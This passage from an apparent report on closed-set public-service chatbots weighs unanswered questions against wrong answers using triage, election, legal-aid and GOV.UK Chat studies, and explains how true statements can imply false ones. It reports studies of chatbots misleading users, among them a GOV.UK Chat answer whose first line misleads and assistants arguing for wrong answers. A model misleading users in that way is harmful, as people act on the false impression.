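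When the researchers gave the same scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. They chose the right action in just over 56 percent, according to Science News. People using those chatbots identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. The control group identified the condition more often, over 40 percent of the time, and the chatbot users did no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

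The large fall from 95 to 35 percent concerns diagnosis. For triage, the relevant fall is about 12 percentage points, from an already poor starting point. The models date from late 2024, so a current one would probably start higher, but it would have the same users. Bean and colleagues found that participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed and struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both. A closed set can solve the second problem by showing a single outcome, but to solve the first, the service has to ask users for the information it needs.

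A good tool can improve people's decisions. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany how urgent a real patient's case was, showed them advice from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT, and asked again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but didn't improve with ChatGPT (54.8 percent before and 54.2 percent after). The researchers entered the symptoms themselves, so participants' poor descriptions can't explain the difference. However, they picked Ada because it did well in earlier tests, and the ChatGPT version was from early 2024. The study is therefore better evidence for choosing a tool carefully than for preferring symptom checkers to language models.

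### Which facts to ask for, and when to ask again

Language models often fail to ask for more information when they need it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed the patient's information in stages. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19 percent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5 percent. The most common error was recommending a non-urgent visit to a doctor too early. The results rely on another model to categorize the answers, and a length limit may have cut off some questions, but the models failed to ask too often for these limitations to be the whole explanation.

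The software should therefore use the applicability conditions in the claim records to decide when to ask. Each condition needs three possible values: yes, no and unknown. The software shows a record only if all its conditions are "yes", and it asks about an unknown condition if the answer could change which record the user sees. If no outcome depends on the user's job, for example, the software shouldn't ask about it, because people may give up at each extra question.

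Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. The service must therefore know the child's age before it shows any advice about treating a fever at home. Similarly, Arizona has two deadlines for fixing a rejected ballot, and the service can ask "Did you sign the envelope?" to find out which one applies.

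The wording of the questions needs approval too. Asking "Is it a bad headache?" can lead to the confusion between "terrible" and "worst ever". It is better to ask about something the user can observe, such as "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?", and provide buttons for the answers. A hybrid can also combine fixed questions with free text. In TriageMD, the system described in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), language models lead users through American Medical Association flowcharts and interpret their replies.

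Before the service shows an outcome, it can repeat the facts it used, such as "You told us that the pain built up over several hours." This lets the user catch a misreading. Noora's nurses would spot at once that the question about a baby's lungs had been misread as a symptom of the mother, but in an automated service only the user can notice such a mistake.

The service should ask again if:

- a reply doesn't answer the question
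- two answers contradict each other
- the user mentions a new symptom
- enough time has passed for an answer to be out of date.

If someone denies trouble breathing and then writes "I can't finish a sentence", the service should act on the more urgent answer without first asking the user to resolve the contradiction. It should ask the emergency questions again if the user returns the next morning, because symptoms can change overnight. If an answer is still unclear after a second attempt, the service should stop asking and use its default.

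### What to show when doubt remains

In a possible emergency, when answers are missing, the service should usually default to the most urgent outcome they could lead to. If the user with the headache can't say how the pain started, the chance of a bleed stays at 1 percent. That is above the 0.5 percent threshold, so the service should tell them to go to hospital.

Applying this rule to every complaint would send too many people to hospital. Someone who asks about a sore toe and skips a question about chest pain probably doesn't need an ambulance. Clinicians should set the default separately for each complaint, weighing harms in the same way as for the threshold. Where an ambulance would be excessive, a same-day call from a nurse may be a better default.

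A case that matches no rule also counts as doubtful. ALLMTS reached the end of the guideline without a "yes" in 9 of its 566 cases. In the TRACE study, the system didn't flag a message about a pregnancy that had passed its due date, because the message contained no symptom from the list. When nurses answer the messages, one of them may still notice the problem, but a chatbot working alone must never take "no rule matched" to mean "treat at home".

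Some people will leave before the last question, and the service cannot show them a default statement once they have left. The first screen should therefore list the signs that mean "call an ambulance now", before the service asks anything.

The safe default for a deadline is normally the earliest one that might apply. If an Arizona voter in the November 2026 election didn't know whether their signature was missing or mismatched, the service should have told them to act by November 3. But on November 5 that default would have been harmful, because a voter with a mismatched signature would have been told it was too late when they still had three days. After November 3, the better default was to tell voters who were unsure to call the county immediately.

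### Whether an open model would choose better

A capable language model can use details that no rule covers, so it might choose better than a fixed engine. This is an objection to building an engine, but not to using a closed set, since a model can also choose from the approved outcomes.

The best evidence for it comes from Jagga and colleagues, who tested four systems with the same language model on 427 messages, including 147 emergencies. The counts below follow from their published rates and leave out a simpler version of TRACE, which did about as well as the full one:

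| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model with the full rules | 123 | 87 |
| TRACE (model finds symptoms, engine applies rules) | 119 | 73 |

The written rules made the big difference. With them, the model caught about as many emergencies as the engine did, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. Janiszewski and colleagues similarly found that their model reached 90 percent accuracy when it only read the chosen guideline and picked an outcome, compared with 95 percent for the full hybrid.

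Language models also compare well with older classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the leading language models never placed a message two or more urgency levels too low, while the trained classifiers did so at rates of 27 to 31 percent. Those classifiers weren't rule engines, so the comparison doesn't show whether language models do better than rule engines.

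The engine's main advantage is that people can find and fix its mistakes. Clinicians can widen the blood-pressure rule themselves, and they have added 48 rules since TRACE went live in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues argue that such changes don't require a new evaluation. That seems too optimistic, because one of TRACE's false alarms came from a rule that covered any prolonged bleeding after birth. A team should rerun its test messages after every new rule. This takes little compute when the engine only has to process symptoms the model has already extracted.

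The engine also makes the results more consistent. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 cases ten times each, the urgency level changed at least once in 20 percent of cases with the model alone and 6 percent with the hybrid.

A service could run both systems and show the more urgent of the two outcomes. On Noora's test messages, the engine missed 28 emergencies and the model with the rules missed 24. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss only about five, but if the same messages confused both systems, the pair could still miss 24. False alarms would rise from 73 to between 87 and 160. Both systems worked from the same translations, so many of their misses probably overlap. A team would have to measure the overlap on its own users' messages before paying for the second system.

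## What users lose when the service cannot answer

Some questions match none of the service's records, however well it chooses among them. For example, a service with only statewide records can't tell the Arizona voter how to fix a mismatched signature without driving to the county recorder's office. It can still reply, and some replies are much more useful than others.

### Five ways to respond

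| Response | What the voter might see | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say so | "We don't have an answer to that." | The question is outside the service's scope | The user has made no progress |
| Ask a clarifying question | "Which county do you live in?" | One missing fact would identify the right record | It wastes time if no record fits any reply |
| Give a partial answer | "You have until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday. How you can confirm your identity depends on your county." | The user can act on part of the answer | The user may take the part for the whole |
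| Hand off to a person | The county election office's phone number | The question is urgent, personal or unusual | Somebody has to be on duty |
| Link to an official source | The county's page on fixing a ballot | The page contains the answer | The user has to find and interpret it |

A service can combine these. The voter above could get the deadline, a sentence explaining that the method depends on the county, and the county's phone number. An expert should approve these messages too, because users will act on them.

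Saying "we don't have an answer" is quick and honest, and it lets the user look elsewhere immediately. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an account of building the UK government's chatbot, concludes that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one.

But a refusal can also be a mistake. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes a review of 200 real questions and answers from a RAG system connected to GOV.UK, the UK government's website. One person asked, "What is the State Pension age?" The system replied that it didn't have that information, although the age was 66 for most people. The same could happen with a closed set if the search misses a record, so the team should regularly check refusals against the set.

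Another person wanted the latest accounts of a local Scouts charity. The system suggested searching GOV.UK or making a freedom of information request, although a public register lists charities' income and spending. The system should link to the page with the answer rather than send people to a home page or through a slow official procedure.

Clarifying questions help when the user has left something out. West Virginia's Secretary of State, Kris Warner, gave an example in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). A voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state could live in any of eight states. The service can resolve this with one question. If it covers only West Virginia, it should ask whether the voter lives there and hand off anyone who doesn't.

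Suggesting questions that the service can answer also helps. Alaska's probate assistant offers follow-up questions for this reason, according to *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025). With a closed set, software can limit its suggestions to questions that have a record, so no suggestion leads to a refusal.

A person can deal with questions that nobody foresaw, but handing off many users is expensive. StateTech's *PTI AI and Cyber Summit* (2025) reports that Monty, a chatbot run by Montgomery County, Maryland, failed to answer 41 percent of 848 inquiries in March 2023, and that a newer version failed to answer 12 percent of 1,868 in March 2025. The newer version also told residents to call 311, the county's phone line, in 11 percent of its responses. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, between about 225 and 430 inquiries in March 2025 still needed another source. A phone line that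 closes at 5:00 p.m. on Friday can't help a voter over the weekend before a Sunday deadline, so the handoff message should include the opening hours and another option.

### What GOV.UK Chat's pilots measured

GOV.UK Chat provides the most data on what users lose when a public chatbot has to stick to official sources. It uses RAG and is not a strictly closed set, because experts have approved its source pages but not the sentences that users read. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a database of about 100,000 pages of government content, split into roughly 700,000 passages. A language model drafts each answer, and another model call checks the draft for advice, tone and quality.

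The first pilot, on the web, had 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service published these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% at the earliest benchmark, 90% in the latest |
| Answer rate for in-scope questions | 88% |
| Average time to answer | 10.7 seconds |
| App users who found it useful | 73% |
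| App users who were satisfied | 64% |

The answer rate is the share of in-scope questions that a service answers. It can be lower than coverage because the service may fail to find an answer it holds. If a closed set has 93 percent coverage and the service finds the right record 95 percent of the time, the answer rate would be about 88 percent.

If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to the questions that GOV.UK Chat answered, then out of 1,000 in-scope questions, about 790 get an accurate answer, 90 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. The inaccurate answers may be less serious than they sound, because assessors accepted an answer only if it met all the standards of published government content, and many of the failures answered part of the question correctly. The Government Digital Service also reports that its chatbot does better than widely used consumer assistants on government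 questions, but it doesn't give those assistants' scores.

The two satisfaction figures are much less certain because the app study analysed only 45 survey responses. The percentages are consistent with counts of 33 and 29 people. The true share who found the chatbot useful could plausibly be from 60 to 85 percent.

Some questions went unanswered in GOV.UK Chat's web pilot because they were ambiguous rather than out of scope. The team then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88 percent of questions. The team hasn't published the earlier rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change helped. A chatbot limited to a closed set would probably answer fewer of the same questions, because someone would have to write and approve a record for every answer that GOV.UK Chat now composes from its 100,000 pages.

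Users also wanted an adviser with access to their personal records, which no collection of public documents could give them. The same demand appears in the comments below the launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). One person had trouble linking an electronic visa to an account and posted their details in the hope that somebody would look into it. Published guidance can explain how the linking normally works, but only someone who can open the account can find out what went wrong. An open chatbot can't do that either, so it would be unfair to blame the restriction for such failures.

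The Government Digital Service is working on handing users over to the right department within the same interface, which will require some care with personal data. The software currently rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it makes requesting a call back awkward. A separate form could collect the number without passing it to the language model.

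A closed set could give users faster answers. In tests with simulated response times, satisfaction rose when answers came faster. The team is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would have to redesign its safety checks, some of which run on the finished text. If the service shows records word for word, the model only has to return a record's number, and the software can then show the whole text at once.

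GOV.UK Chat became available to app users without publicity on March 26, 2026. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* says that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch in mid-May, and that it performed as well as it had in the pilot. It also says that The Times reported an error about tax-free childcare around the launch. If all 15,000 questions were in scope and the service answered 88 percent of them, about 1,800 would have gone unanswered in those seven weeks.

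Telling people the chatbot's scope beforehand should prevent some of these failures. The app's first screen describes what the chatbot is for, and the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains why the team took care not to overstate this. Users had found the chatbot more capable than they expected from a government service, and people who expect more will presumably ask for more.

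### The Woebot trial

Scripted replies can also make users feel misunderstood. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 79 adults to a scripted version of the mental-health chatbot Woebot and 81 to a generative version for two weeks.

Both versions asked users about their problem, described it back and asked whether the description was right. For example, a user of the generative version wrote that the day had been stressful and they were depressed. The chatbot replied that the stress of the day seemed to have left them feeling down, and the user agreed. The generative version got 286 of 292 problems right (98 percent), and the scripted version 178 of 258 (69 percent).

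This difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even though many users described several problems. But it had no visible effect on satisfaction, which averaged 24 for the scripted version and 23.5 for the generative version on a scale from 8 to 32. In the scripted group, 34 percent correctly guessed which version they had, compared with 66 percent of the generative group, so about two thirds of each group may have believed they were using the generative version.

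The trial lasted only two weeks and was too small to test for differences between the groups. It excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so it can't show how either version would have handled the users at greatest risk. Woebot Health paid for the trial, and its employees ran it.

The technology was also old. Recruitment took place in October 2023, and most of the generative features used text-davinci-003, which is now far out of date. A current model would probably understand users at least as well, whether it wrote the replies or only selected approved ones. The scripted version had to sort problems with the tools of its time, so the gap of 29 percentage points probably exaggerates what users would lose now. The test also measured whether users felt that the chatbot had understood them, not whether they got correct answers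 to factual questions.

The researchers read all 2,207 texts that the generative version produced. None contained medical advice, a diagnosis, offensive language or an answer to an off-topic question. But one user who wrote only that they felt hungover got a reply suggesting that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Although this reply broke none of the trial's rules, a clinician would be very unlikely to approve it for a closed set.

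### Legal information and legal advice

A legal service should decline to answer some questions. The National Center for State Courts' *Legal advice vs. legal information* explains that legal information covers the court's rules and a person's options, such as which forms to fill out and when to appear. Legal advice covers strategy, or what the person should do to get the best outcome. Court staff in the US can give information but not advice, because they must stay neutral between the two sides of a case.

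In US law, the difference also determines what people without a law licence may do. Under the usual rule, as Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, anyone may provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. The details vary by state. England and Wales let people who aren't lawyers give most kinds of legal advice.

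The Indiana courts' *How court staff can and cannot assist with your case* says staff can usually answer questions that start with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not ones that start with "should" or "whether". In probate, "How do I transfer my father's car?" is a request for information, while "Should I open a probate case or use the short form?" is a request for advice. Staff can explain both procedures but can't suggest which one to follow.

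A chatbot shouldn't apply this test literally, because people often ask for advice without using those words. In 2026 the UK legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab published a study of people who had used chatbots for legal problems. One user whose landlord wanted to keep their whole deposit asked, "What do i do?" The question starts with "what", but a useful answer depends on the tenancy agreement, the state of the flat and how much the tenant is willing to risk.

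JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16 percent) had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of them shared their conversations. People most often asked about their rights and options. Many also wanted the chatbot to write or improve a letter, and some wanted it to check their lawyer's work or reassure them.

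JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes nine examples of what users asked. Only one is clearly a request for general information, about what happens in court. In others, users ask for a script for a phone call with a bailiff, ask for tactics in a divorce, or ask whether an employer can take back a job offer. These examples may not be typical, because people chose which conversations to share and the researchers didn't count how many questions called for advice.

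People usually look for legal help when something has already gone wrong, and the general rule tells them only part of what they need. A tenant who learns that a landlord may deduct money for damage still has to decide whether to dispute a particular deduction. People with a lawyer can ask the lawyer, but those who rely on legal aid or a free service often have nobody else to ask, so they ask the chatbot.

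A service limited to a closed set may also give legal advice, even if every record contains only general information. If the service asks about the estate and then shows "You can use form P-110", it has arguably applied the law to the user's situation. A record that lists the conditions and lets the user check them is legally safer but harder to use. In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced documents such as wills, amounted to the practice of law. The state then changed its statute to exempt software with a disclaimer. A team should therefore get a legal opinion for each state it covers before it lets software match records to users.

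General chatbots are far less cautious. Escher and colleagues took 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence, turned the clients' situations into prompts, and gave them to 23 chatbot models. The models gave legal advice in 58.4 percent of 26,910 responses, and newer models did so more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than that of the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts asked for things that courts had reserved for lawyers, so ordinary users would probably get advice less often.

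Unlicensed advice isn't necessarily bad, but the four lawyers who reviewed 40 of these conversations found serious problems. The chatbots often didn't ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, some of the steps they suggested could have drawn the authorities' attention to people at risk of deportation. The panel was small, and the lawyers could see the researchers' labels while they read. The study also didn't compare people who got this advice with people who got no help, the comparison that matters most to a service deciding whether to refuse.

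Refusing too often can also harm users. *Safe Harbor National Scan* describes how people without lawyers miss deadlines, file the wrong forms, present their cases badly or give up when rules against legal advice make court staff too cautious. So when a user asks for advice, a closed service should show any records about their deadlines and options, then refer them to a named legal-aid office. For the tenant, the service could explain how to dispute a deduction and by when, and give the number of a housing adviser who can look at the agreement.

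The service should also repeat the referral if the user keeps asking. Escher and colleagues found that 22 of the 23 models recommended a lawyer or legal-aid organisation less often in their second reply than in their first. Ordinary software can prevent this drop by adding the referral every time.

### An election chatbot trial in Maryland

A trial planned for the November 2026 midterms could show whether voters benefit from a chatbot that relies on official sources. Under the plan in the University of Maryland's *VIOLETS*, researchers would randomly assign Montgomery County residents to chat with the VIOLETS election chatbot, search for election information, or answer unrelated questions. They predicted that the chatbot would increase trust in election officials, knowledge of procedures, confidence in vote counting and political engagement.

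VIOLETS is also a RAG system. For each question, it gives a small OpenAI model seven passages from state and county election websites. The project page lists the model as GPT-4o-mini, but the diagram *VIOLETS System Architecture* lists GPT-5-nano. Software removes links to unofficial sites and, if the passages don't contain enough information, sends the question to a person for review.

The comparison between chatting and searching is the most useful part of the design because both groups get election information, so a difference between them would show what the conversation adds. But no group uses a closed set, so the trial can't show what users would lose or gain if the chatbot could display only approved text. The diagram's sample answer, that Maryland's registration deadline is October 13, could equally be a stored record.

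The researchers had not published results by early December 2026. The University of Maryland's *News and Impact* page mentions a public demonstration in April and a conference talk, but no trial outcomes. When the results come out, it would help to know how many questions went to human review and how long those voters waited, because an answer that arrives the next morning is too late for someone who asks an hour before the polls close.

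### When a closed set does less harm

A service has to weigh the harm from leaving questions unanswered against the harm from answering them wrongly. The comparison needs four numbers:

- *c* is the share of in-scope questions that the closed service answers.
- *e* is the share of its answers that lead to harm.
- *u* is the share of unanswered questions that lead to harm, perhaps because the user gives up or waits too long.
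- *o* is the share of all in-scope questions that lead to harm if an open model handles them, including any it declines to answer.

The closed set does less harm overall if:

*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *u* < *o*

GOV.UK Chat's answer rate gives *c* = 0.88. Nobody has measured the other three for a service like this, so the values here are only illustrative. With *e* = 0.5 percent and *u* = 5 percent, the total is:

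0.88 × 0.5% + 0.12 × 5% = 0.44% + 0.60% = 1.04%

Out of 10,000 questions put to the closed set, 44 lead to harm because of a wrong answer and 60 because there was no answer, for a total of 104. The closed set therefore causes less harm than the open model if the open model's harm rate is 2 percent, and slightly more if it is 1 percent. Even if the team removed every error from its answers, the 60 cases caused by missing answers would remain.

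Changing one number at a time shows where improvements would help:

| Change | Harm from wrong answers | Harm from no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 0.60% | 1.04% |
| Answer rate falls to 81% | 0.41% | 0.95% | 1.36% |
| Half as many answers cause harm | 0.22% | 0.60% | 0.82% |
| Half as many unanswered questions cause harm | 0.44% | 0.30% | 0.74% |

Better handoffs would help more here than better answers. The 81 percent in the second row is the lowest coverage estimate from the example question log. A team with that answer rate would still do better than an open model with a 2 percent harm rate, but not one with a 1 percent harm rate.

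The value of *u* depends heavily on what people do after a refusal. If they all go straight to the open model, they run the same risk as if they had started there. The closed set is then safer overall if the answers it does give cause less harm than the open model's answers to the same questions would. This is the best case for a closed set, and it is partly realistic. In JUSTICE's survey, only 6 percent of people who used a chatbot for a legal problem relied on it alone, and they used 3.7 sources of help on average. But these people had already found several places to ask, and someone who is ill, frightened or short of time may stop after the first refusal.

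A team can estimate *u* by following up with people who got no answer and agree to be contacted. Suppose it reaches 200 of them and finds that 10 came to harm. The estimate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the closed set's total harm rate would be between about 0.8 and 1.5 percent, so the team still couldn't tell whether the closed set does better than an open model with a harm rate of 1 percent. The estimate could also be too low if the people who fared worst are the hardest to reach.

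The formula counts every harm equally, which is reasonable only if the harms are similarly serious. A rejected form shouldn't count as much as a missed deadline. The team can weight each harm and compare the weighted totals. It should also run the calculation separately for each kind of question, because *u* is probably tiny for polling hours but could be very high for chest pain.

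## How approved statements can imply something false

In the comparison of harms above, *e* counts every answer that leads a user to harm, even if the answer is true. Users may act on an implied claim, which is an unapproved statement they infer from how the service chose, ordered or left out approved ones. The binding can't block an implied claim because the claim never appears in the output. An expert who checks each record for truth won't find it either.

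### Why people infer more than they read

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how this happens between people. Speakers usually cooperate, he argued, and listeners expect them to follow four kinds of rule, which he called maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
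- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In an example from Grice, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver will assume it is, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. If the garage is shut, the remark has misled the driver even though it is true.

The driver's reasoning goes roughly like this:

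1. The passer-by told me about a garage.
2. I have no reason to think they aren't trying to help.
3. They wouldn't have mentioned it unless they thought it might be open.
4. So they want me to believe that it might be open.

With a closed set, step 3 no longer works. A poll worker would probably tell a voter who was running late that people in line at closing time can still vote. If the set only has a record for the closing time, the chatbot can't add this, and the voter can't see why.

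Listeners can sometimes tell that an answer is incomplete. In another of Grice's examples, a speaker is asked where a friend lives and replies that it's somewhere in the South of France. The listener wants to visit the friend and needs to know the town, so they conclude that the speaker doesn't know it. But "Polls close at 7 p.m." looks like a full answer, so the voter has no reason to ask for the rest.

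A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a few words, such as "but you can still vote if you're in line by then", or say that they can't tell the listener more. A service can do both, but only if somebody has noticed the false conclusion.

On Grice's account, a speaker implies something only if they intend the listener to conclude it, or are at least willing to let them. Stored text has no intentions, and the person who approved it may never have thought of the conclusion. A strict reader of Grice could therefore say that the chatbot implies nothing. This might matter in arguments about blame, but the voter still draws the false conclusion and goes home.

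### A £33,000 pension and the winter fuel payment

The UK's winter fuel payment helps older people with heating bills. The government takes it back through the tax system from anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. In one, a user with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give the payment back. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

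This is correct only if the user has little other income:

| Other taxable income | Total | Does the user lose the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £33,000 | No |
| £150 a month from a part-time job | £34,800 | No |
| £200 a month from a part-time job | £35,400 | Yes |
| A State Pension of £12,000 a year | £45,000 | Yes |

The last row shows a realistic risk. Anyone who gets the payment is old enough for the State Pension, and "my pension" could easily mean only a pension from a former employer.

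The chatbot then suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold, and it linked to the right guidance. LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line. LITRG didn't test whether they do, and the sum at stake is at most a few hundred pounds. But the worry is plausible, because the first line answers the question completely.

A closed set might not do better here than GOV.UK Chat, which writes its own answers. Suppose the set contains this record: "You can keep your winter fuel payment if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." The statement is true and includes its condition. But a user who has just mentioned a £33,000 pension sees £35,000 in the reply and compares the two. They have good reason to think the pension is the right figure to compare, since they asked about it and the service replied with this statement.

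The other two answers that LITRG describes are easier cases. When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay. A competent approver would catch this plain error. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filling in a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other factors could still require a return. LITRG called this answer comprehensive. It shows the chatbot could add the kind of warning that the pension answer needed at the start.

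### Six routes to a false belief

A record can leave out an exception. "Adults can take ibuprofen to bring down a fever" is true as a general statement, but doctors usually advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy, and a pregnant user who reads the statement may take it. No binding fixes this, because the approved text itself omits the exception.

The set can also cover only one side of a decision. A legal service might have a record saying that if you win a small claim, the court will usually order the other side to repay your court fee. If no record covers what you may owe if you lose, or the possibility that you win and never get paid, someone deciding whether to sue sees only reasons to go ahead. Each record would pass review on its own, so a reviewer can find the gap only by reading the whole set and asking what someone making this decision would want to know.

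The order and emphasis of approved statements can mislead even if nothing is missing. A triage record might begin "Most headaches are harmless and go away by themselves" and end with the signs that call for an ambulance. A frightened person could take the opening as the answer and stop reading before reaching those signs.

Two true claims can suggest a third that is false. An Arizona voter might read "You can return your ballot by mail" followed by "The deadline for returning your ballot is 7 p.m. on Election Day" and conclude that mailing the ballot that afternoon is fine, but it has to arrive by 7 p.m. A service that shows one record per reply avoids showing the two together, though a voter who asks two questions in a row can still combine the answers.

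A bare yes or no misleads because it implies that the user's framing of the question is right. Someone asks, "Can I still vote if I've moved?" and the service replies, "Yes." The voter thinks there is nothing else to do, and may turn up at the wrong polling place with an out-of-date registration. The "No" about the winter fuel payment likewise implied that only the pension mattered.

Finally, a stock reply can appear in the wrong context. A health service might acknowledge each message with "Thanks, that's good to hear." That reply is fine after "I slept well," but after "I've stopped taking my blood pressure tablets" it sounds like approval, which is dangerous. An approver looking for factual errors may overlook the problem because the sentence hardly makes a claim.

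### What users conclude from silence

The effect of a missing exception can be surprisingly large. Suppose a legal service explains how to appeal against a decision, and a shorter deadline applies to 20 percent of its users. A helpful adviser who knew the user's case would mention the shorter deadline nine times in ten when it applied, and never when it didn't. A user who hears nothing about it, and who thinks of the chatbot as that kind of adviser, can use Bayes' rule:

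*chance that the exception applies = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.4 percent*

Few people would do the sum, but the reasoning is familiar: if that mattered for me, they would have told me. It is sound reasoning about a helpful adviser. If the set has no record about the shorter deadline, however, every user hears nothing, whether or not it applies to them:

| Among 1,000 users | Helpful adviser | Set without the record |
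|---|---|---|
| Exception applies, user hears about it | 180 | 0 |
| Exception applies, user hears nothing | 20 | 200 |
| Exception doesn't apply, user hears nothing | 800 | 800 |
| Share of silent cases where it applies | 2.4% | 20% |

So the user's estimate is about eight times too low, and the 180 people an adviser would have warned get no warning. Nobody had to intend this, and the approver may have read every record carefully and found each one true.

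A user who suspects that the set has no record on the subject can still be misled. If the user puts the chance of this at 30 percent, the chance of silence when the exception applies is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The user's estimate that the exception applies then rises to 8.5 percent (0.074 ÷ 0.874), which is still less than half the true figure of 20 percent. The estimate would reach 20 percent only if the user were certain that the set had no record on the subject.

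The false implication is stronger when the service looks thorough. If a service asks five questions about someone's case before it answers, it seems to have checked everything, so the user might reasonably expect it to mention an exception 99 times in 100 if it applied. When the service doesn't mention the exception, the user's estimate of the chance that it applies falls to 0.25 percent. The service should still ask for the facts that determine which record applies, but each question gives the user more reason to think that it has considered whatever it doesn't mention.

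### Why distrusting silence doesn't work

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a well-known result in economics about listeners who distrust silence. It considers a seller who can't lie about a product but can withhold information.

Suppose products come in five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, and a seller can prove the grade at no cost. If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, they will value it as a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by proving it. That leaves only grades 1 to 3 unlabelled, so buyers lower their estimate to 2, and sellers with a 3 now gain by proving theirs. The estimate then falls to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove theirs too. In the end, buyers' scepticism has forced every seller with a grade above 1 to disclose it, and buyers are right to assume that an unlabelled product is a 1.

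The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information, could reveal it, and wants to look good. Users of a closed set don't know any of this, and they can't see whether the set has a record about the shorter deadline. The chatbot also isn't hiding anything, since it can't say anything about a subject nobody has written about. If users assumed the worst anyway, they would all conclude that the shorter deadline applied to them, and 80 percent would be wrong. Users who trust the silence would put the chance that the shorter deadline applies at 2.4 percent, and users who distrust it completely would put it at 100 percent. The right response is to ignore the silence and stay at 20 percent, but users can do that only if they know what the set omits.

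It is rarely obvious what a chatbot's sources leave out. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) mentions that GOV.UK Chat uses the government's general guidance but not the tax authority's manuals, which explain its rules in detail. A tax professional would know how much that excludes, but most pensioners wouldn't.

Milgrom's reasoning is more useful when the operator has something to gain. If an insurer's chatbot about rejected claims never mentions a right to appeal, a customer might be wise to suspect that there is one.

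Users also cannot be expected to learn from experience how far to trust a service. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the good assistant 67 percent of the time and the bad one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the bad assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the good one 38 percent.

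The experiment tested assistants that argued for falsehoods, not assistants that left facts out. But an omission should be harder to notice than a false argument, and users of a real service get feedback late or never. Someone who loses a winter fuel payment may not find out for months, and many people will ask an election chatbot only one question a year.

### Experiments with misleading truths

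Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering". In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the failures or falsely say the car had never had problems. Others could either admit the failures or say, truthfully, that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

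Of the participants who could palter (mislead with true statements), 71 percent chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 55 percent of those who had to lie to do it. The palter was more popular even though the rules gave it only a 60 percent chance of a sale and gave the lie 80 percent. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical. The experiment shows that people feel much better about misleading someone if each sentence is true. It can't show how well true statements mislead buyers, because the researchers set the chances of a sale themselves.

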